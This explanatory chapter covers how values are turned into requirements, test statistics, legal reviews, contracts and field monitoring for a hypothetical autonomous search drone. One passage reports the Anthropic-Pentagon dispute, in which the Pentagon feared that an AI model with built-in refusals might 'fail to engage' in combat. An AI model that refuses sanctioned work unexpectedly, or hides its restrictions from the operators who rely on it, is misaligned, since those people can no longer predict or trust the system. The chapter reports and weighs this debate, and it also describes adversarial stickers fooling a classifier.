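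Unlike the other values, dignity can't be traded off at all on the strict reading. A team that accepts this reading should treat dignity as a limit. For any attack on people, it should reject both the version with a human veto and the version without a human, since either would let the drone select and kill someone without a person having decided that he must die. A team that gives dignity a weight of 0.1 has rejected Heyns's view rather than compromised with it, because other values can then outweigh dignity.

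A consequentialist can also support a strict rule against weapons that target people, if she thinks armies would misjudge any exceptions. She and Heyns could then vote for the same treaty. They would disagree about it only if good evidence showed that such weapons saved many lives, in which case she would want to change the rule.

### Writing values as rules and checking them by computer

A complicated weapon may have hundreds of requirements, and the people who wrote them may not notice when two clash. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) propose writing human values as formal rules so that software can find the conflicts before anyone builds the system. Engineers and stakeholders first record the values as goals, along with what the system should do and how it should adapt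 to change. A program then translates the goals into a rule language called SLEEC, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural.

A SLEEC rule states how the system must respond to a certain event, and may include a deadline and exceptions. One such rule requires the system to explain any adaptation of its behaviour within two minutes. This turns a value like transparency into an event, a response and a time limit, all of which a computer can check.

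The checking tool looks for two kinds of conflict. In a vacuous conflict, a rule can never apply without the system breaking another rule. If one rule required the search drone to fire within five seconds of confirming a target and another required it to wait ten seconds for a veto, the drone would break one of them every time it confirmed a target. A situational conflict arises only in certain circumstances. For example, the drone might have to transmit its images before every attack and also keep radio silence whenever the enemy is listening. These rules conflict only when it finds a target while the enemy is listening. A design team could easily overlook this conflict, but the tool would report the circumstances that cause it.

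Silva Junior and colleagues tested their method on a medical body sensor network, not a weapon. The network monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. The tool showed that if a patient withdrew consent to full monitoring while the system was tracking her outdoors, one rule required the tracking to stop and another required it to continue.

Two requirements specialists and the sensor system's engineer then negotiated a solution. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed that the system should anonymise the data and change how it transmits them, and they removed the rule against tracking patients outdoors after a change of consent. The software had revealed the conflict, but no patient took part in resolving it, even though the rule existed for patients' sake. Designers of a weapon could likewise remove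 a restriction that exists for the people the weapon flies over, without involving them in the decision.

Silva Junior and colleagues separate "hard" ethics, such as safety and certification, which is non-negotiable, from "soft" ethics, such as privacy and fairness, which allows trade-offs. For the search drone, the team would have to decide whether dignity is hard or soft before running the check. It would also have to express each value through events and measurements that the drone can detect. The team could easily write a rule that the drone must hold fire when a crew surrenders, and the tool could confirm that this rule is consistent with the others, even if the drone's cameras cannot recognise a surrender.

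## Checking that the finished weapon respects the values

A drone built to a consistent set of rules may break them in use, or follow them all and still not achieve their purpose. Engineers treat these as two separate problems. *A Socio‑Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life‑Cycles*, a chapter by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues from the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses "verification" for checking a system against its specifications and "validation" for checking that it behaves as intended.

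Suppose the search drone attacks almost no civilian vehicles in its first month, but people in the district are so afraid of it that they stop driving, and a woman in labour never reaches the hospital. The drone has stayed within its limit on mistakes, but a civilian has still died because of it. Testers would have had to talk to people in the district to discover this, since tests on a firing range could not have shown it.

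### Testing for one mistake in 10,000

The limit of 1 civilian vehicle in 10,000 followed from the share of military traffic and the share of wrong targets the team would accept. To check it, testers show the drone civilian vehicles and count how many it classes as military. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through *n* vehicles without a mistake would be 0.9999 to the power *n*. The testers want that chance to be at most 5 per cent, so

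*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

The drone must assess about 30,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake before testers can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is within its limit. At one vehicle a minute, that takes 500 hours of flying. If the drone makes one mistake, testers need about 47,000 vehicles in total, and if it makes two, about 63,000.

"95 per cent confidence" means that a drone at or above the limit would pass such a test at most 5 per cent of the time, not that there is a 95 per cent probability that the drone is good enough. A supplier can exploit this if it is allowed to repeat the test, since a drone exactly at the limit has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten tests. The ministry therefore has to fix the number of trials beforehand and hear about every failure.

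Good drones would often fail the test too. A drone that makes mistakes at half the permitted rate would pass only 22 per cent of the time, and one that makes them at a tenth of the permitted rate would pass 74 per cent. Suppliers will understandably complain. A larger test that allows a few mistakes would be a fair response, though suppliers may prefer a smaller one.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers film 300 vehicles 100 times each, they have 30,000 results, but the drone may misidentify the same van every time. In the worst case, the results count as only 300 independent trials, which support a limit of 1 in 100. Testing the required limit separately in each of five districts, as the requirement on justice suggests, would take 150,000 vehicles. Simulated images are cheaper, but someone has to show that the drone responds to them as it does to real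 vehicles.

Rare events are even harder to test. An army might be able to stage 300 surrenders with actors. If the drone held its fire every time, the testers could claim only that it fails less than once in 100 surrenders.

### When the test results stop applying

The test results hold only for conditions like those of the test. If testers filmed in summer, they know little about how the drone identifies vehicles under snow. If civilians start driving old army trucks, the false positive rate will rise even though the software hasn't changed. The ministry could limit the drone to the seasons and regions it was tested in, a restriction commanders can follow and inspectors can check.

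An error rate measured on ordinary traffic does not show how often a drone will fail against an enemy who looks for ways to deceive its sensors. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign in 85 per cent of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. An enemy could use similar tricks to hide a rocket launcher, or to make a bus look like one so that the drone attacks it, and then blame the drone's owner for the deaths. Testers can hire people to try to fool the drone, but if those people fail, it only shows that the tricks they tried did not work.

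After a software update, some of the old test evidence may no longer count. A new map does not affect the classifier, but a retrained classifier may make mistakes that the old one did not, so strictly the testers should start again with 30,000 vehicles. They should use different vehicles, since the engineers may have trained the update on the old ones. Armies will find this slow. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) write in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that the war in Ukraine has shown that an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy adapts. If an update fixes a dangerous fault, the safest course is to ground the drone until the tests are finished, though soldiers then have to do without it.

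### The legal weapons review

Most states have a legal duty to check new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would, "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. The duty applies while a state is studying, developing or buying the weapon, so the review must begin before the weapon enters service. The United States, Israel and India are among the states that have not joined the protocol, although the United States has required reviews under its own rules since 1974.

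Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective. They can also approve a weapon with restrictions. They might allow the search drone only on roads that the army has closed to civilians.

A legal review checks whether a weapon complies with the law, so it would not test whether civilians in one district face a greater risk than those in another, or whether families can find out what happened. It could consider dignity only under the Martens clause, which the ICRC tells states to consider in its 2006 guide to these reviews.

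Nobody knows how many states carry out reviews, because the protocol does not require them to report or publish anything. Estimates from the 2010s suggest that around 20 of the more than 170 parties had a regular procedure. Each state also reviews its own weapons, and the reviewing lawyers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon.

The procedure is poorly suited to software. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol does not define "new", which made little difference for a rifle but matters for a program that changes every month. The protocol also does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare", so a state could decide that software which only recommends targets needs no review. A sensible rule would be to repeat the review whenever a change could affect what the system attacks or recommends for attack.

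A drone that kept learning in flight would be harder to review, because by its second mission it would no longer be running the program the lawyers had approved. They could still approve limits enforced by separate, fixed software, such as the boundary of the search area. But they could not know the drone's false positive rate within that boundary, which is the most important thing to know when it searches a busy road.

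### Writing values into the contract

A ministry has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. Goussac and Boulanin, writing for SIPRI, argue that states should turn their principles for military AI into "explicit, testable and contractable" requirements at this stage, because adding them to a finished design is difficult. The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. Goussac and Boulanin also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols.

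For the search drone, the contract could make payment depend on a test with vehicles that the ministry chooses and the supplier has never seen. It could also require the supplier to disclose known faults, give the legal reviewers the documents they need, and pay for new tests after each update.

These clauses do little if the ministry has to take the supplier's word for the results. Goussac and Boulanin therefore say that states need their own testers or independent ones they trust. In November 2025 the British defence ministry began piloting such a service, the AI Model Arena, which measures AI models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A model could do well on all four and still be used in a weapon that treats civilians unfairly, unless someone adds a benchmark for fairness.

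Pressure to field weapons quickly works against these checks. In 2023 the Pentagon's Replicator initiative set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Britain's procurement model of 2024 favours delivering a "minimum deployable capability" quickly and improving it later. This approach is reasonable for radios, but for the search drone it matters a great deal what the minimum includes. If the first version can find rocket launchers but its false positive rate isn't proven until the third, drivers on the road risk being mistaken for targets in the meantime. Goussac and Boulanin found that neither country's public documents explain how to combine speed with thorough review.

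They are more hopeful about closer cooperation with suppliers, because it could make officials explain why they want AI for a task at all. But they acknowledge that suppliers may also use this cooperation to influence what the ministry asks for.

A more basic limitation of a contract is that only its parties can enforce it. If the ministry waives the test because it is in a hurry, the supplier will not object, and the people on the road have no say. Requirements that protect outsiders need an enforcer other than the buyer, such as a legislature or an independent inspector.

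### When the supplier wants limits

Sometimes the supplier wants stricter limits than the buyer. The American company Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, spent much of 2026 in a dispute with the Pentagon over such limits. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work.

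Anthropic sued over both designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The government's case was about reliability in battle and who makes the decisions. Anthropic had put restrictions both in its contracts and in the model's training, and the court's majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear a defence system might "fail to engage". It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

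Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Good enough test results could in principle answer this argument, since it concerns the current state of the technology. Catholic theologians who support the company went further, telling the court that Anthropic's position conforms with Catholic teaching, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

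The department's worry about unexpected refusals is serious, because a soldier who relies on a system needs to know beforehand what it will not do, and a restriction that first appears in combat could get her killed. This is a good reason to insist that suppliers disclose and test every restriction, or to buy from someone else. It is less clear whether it also justifies a law against supply chain risks. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress wrote that law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

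In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing. For now, a manufacturer that builds on another company's model faces the risk that the model will refuse a task and the risk that the government will ban the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, warns contractors who rely on Claude about the risk of a ban.

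Limits set by suppliers are a weak safeguard for civilians. They last only as long as the company keeps its policy; Google, for example, abandoned its pledge on weapons. A ministry can also buy from a competitor that sets fewer limits.

### Monitoring the weapon in use

In TNO's model, four feedback loops run for as long as the weapon is in service. Governance, which covers laws and principles, is the outermost and slowest loop. Design and development sit inside it, and operation is the innermost and fastest. Each loop sets requirements for the loops inside it and receives reports from them. If the search drone keeps mistaking a certain kind of tractor for a rocket launcher, operators can avoid farmland that same day, engineers can retrain the classifier over the following weeks, and regulators can later ask why the tests did not include tractors.

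Heijnen and colleagues also discuss a step between development and use that they think people often neglect, when someone configures the weapon for a particular mission. An engineer may have tested the drone with one list of targets, while the commander enters a different list an hour before launch.

Investigators need records to learn from an attack. GC REAIM recommends an audit trail that covers the training data, the model's settings, every software patch, the system's outputs and the points at which people intervened. Without the patch history, investigators who find a fault cannot tell whether the drones in use still have it. The commission also wants a channel for people inside the organisation to report malfunctions, enemy tricks and breaches of ethical rules, and an obligation to end a project under certain conditions.

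Monitoring can also show whether the test result holds in use. Suppose the drones fly over 2,000 different civilian vehicles a day. At the permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, they would wrongly attack about one every five days, or six in a 30-day month. At that rate, 12 or more mistakes would happen in only about one month in fifty, so a month with 12 would be strong evidence that the drones' error rate had risen above the limit. The ministry could agree in advance to ground the drones at that number, but it should not wait that long if a single attack reveals a fault it can fix. Even within their specification, drones at the permitted rate would attack more than 70 civilian vehicles a year.

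Mistakes are harder to count in war than on a test range. Investigators may be unable to tell whether a burnt-out vehicle was military, and an army that counts only complaints will miss mistakes that harmed families who are dead, have fled or are afraid to complain. Investigators should therefore examine a random sample of attacks, including those nobody has complained about.

Air accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to others, partly so that pilots and mechanics will talk to them. The same approach would help engineers improve the drone, but it would not give a bereaved family anyone to hold accountable for the attack. An army needs one inquiry to find causes and a separate one to establish who is accountable.

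### When values change

A weapon may stay in service for decades, and people's values may change in that time. Van de Poel distinguishes five kinds of value change. New values may emerge, an existing value may become relevant to a technology, or people may change their views on how important a value is, what it means, or which norms and requirements follow from it.

Landmines show that a weapon can violate values that changed after it was deployed. Armies laid millions of them when few people objected. In 1997 states agreed on a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but mines from earlier wars, which nobody could update or switch off, were still in the ground and went on killing people.

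Van de Poel suggests that designers prepare for changing values by making a product adaptable, so that people can alter it later; flexible, so that they can use it differently without altering it; or robust, so that it respects the new values as it is. The search drone's threshold and time limit are adaptable because a software update can change them. That is useful if the public becomes less willing to accept mistakes, but an army that is losing a war can also use an update to permit more mistakes. Designers could let any commander tighten the limits but require permission from outside the chain of command to relax them.

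Heijnen and colleagues write about realigning a system when values change, but a design team shouldn't follow every change. If people have simply got used to reports of dead farmers after years of war, an engineer has no good reason to relax the drone's limit. The team should ask what argument or new information changed people's minds, and ignore the change if there was none.

### Signs that the check is failing

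A principle that no test result could contradict is a warning sign. If a ministry says its drone is "responsible" but cannot name a result that would have made it cancel the project, the word has had no effect on the design. The Pentagon projects whose requirements did not match the department's own tenets may have this problem.

Secrecy is harder to judge because some of it is legitimate. But a ministry can publish how many civilian vehicles it tested the classifier on, in which conditions and with how many mistakes, without revealing how the classifier works. People from the area where the drone will fly can also take part in the check, at least those in exile. They have the most to lose, and they are left out if everyone consulted works for the ministry or the manufacturer. Heijnen and colleagues list citizens in a mission area among the stakeholders whom developers are not used to involving.

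The third sign is ethical language used to win acceptance. A company may advertise its drone as "precise" and "humane" without giving an error rate, or hire an ethicist after the design is finished. Motives are hard to prove, and a company can want both good publicity and safe drones. The project's history is easier to check. If the ethical review never delayed the drone, changed a requirement or cost anyone money, it was probably for show.

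### A checklist for the reviewer

1. Which values did the team start from, who chose them, and which did it leave without requirements?
2. For each requirement, what could go wrong for the people it protects even if the weapon meets it?
3. How many independent trials support each error rate, in which conditions, and how many earlier tests did the weapon fail?
4. Who tested it, and would they have lost anything by reporting bad results?
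5. Has anyone tried seriously to deceive it?
6. Did lawyers review this version, and which changes would oblige them to review it again?
7. What restrictions has the supplier built in, and do the operators know about them?
8. Who can relax the limits on the weapon's use, and does anyone outside the chain of command find out?
9. How would the army learn that the weapon had killed the wrong people if nobody complained?
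10. What result would take the weapon out of service, and who has the authority to do it?
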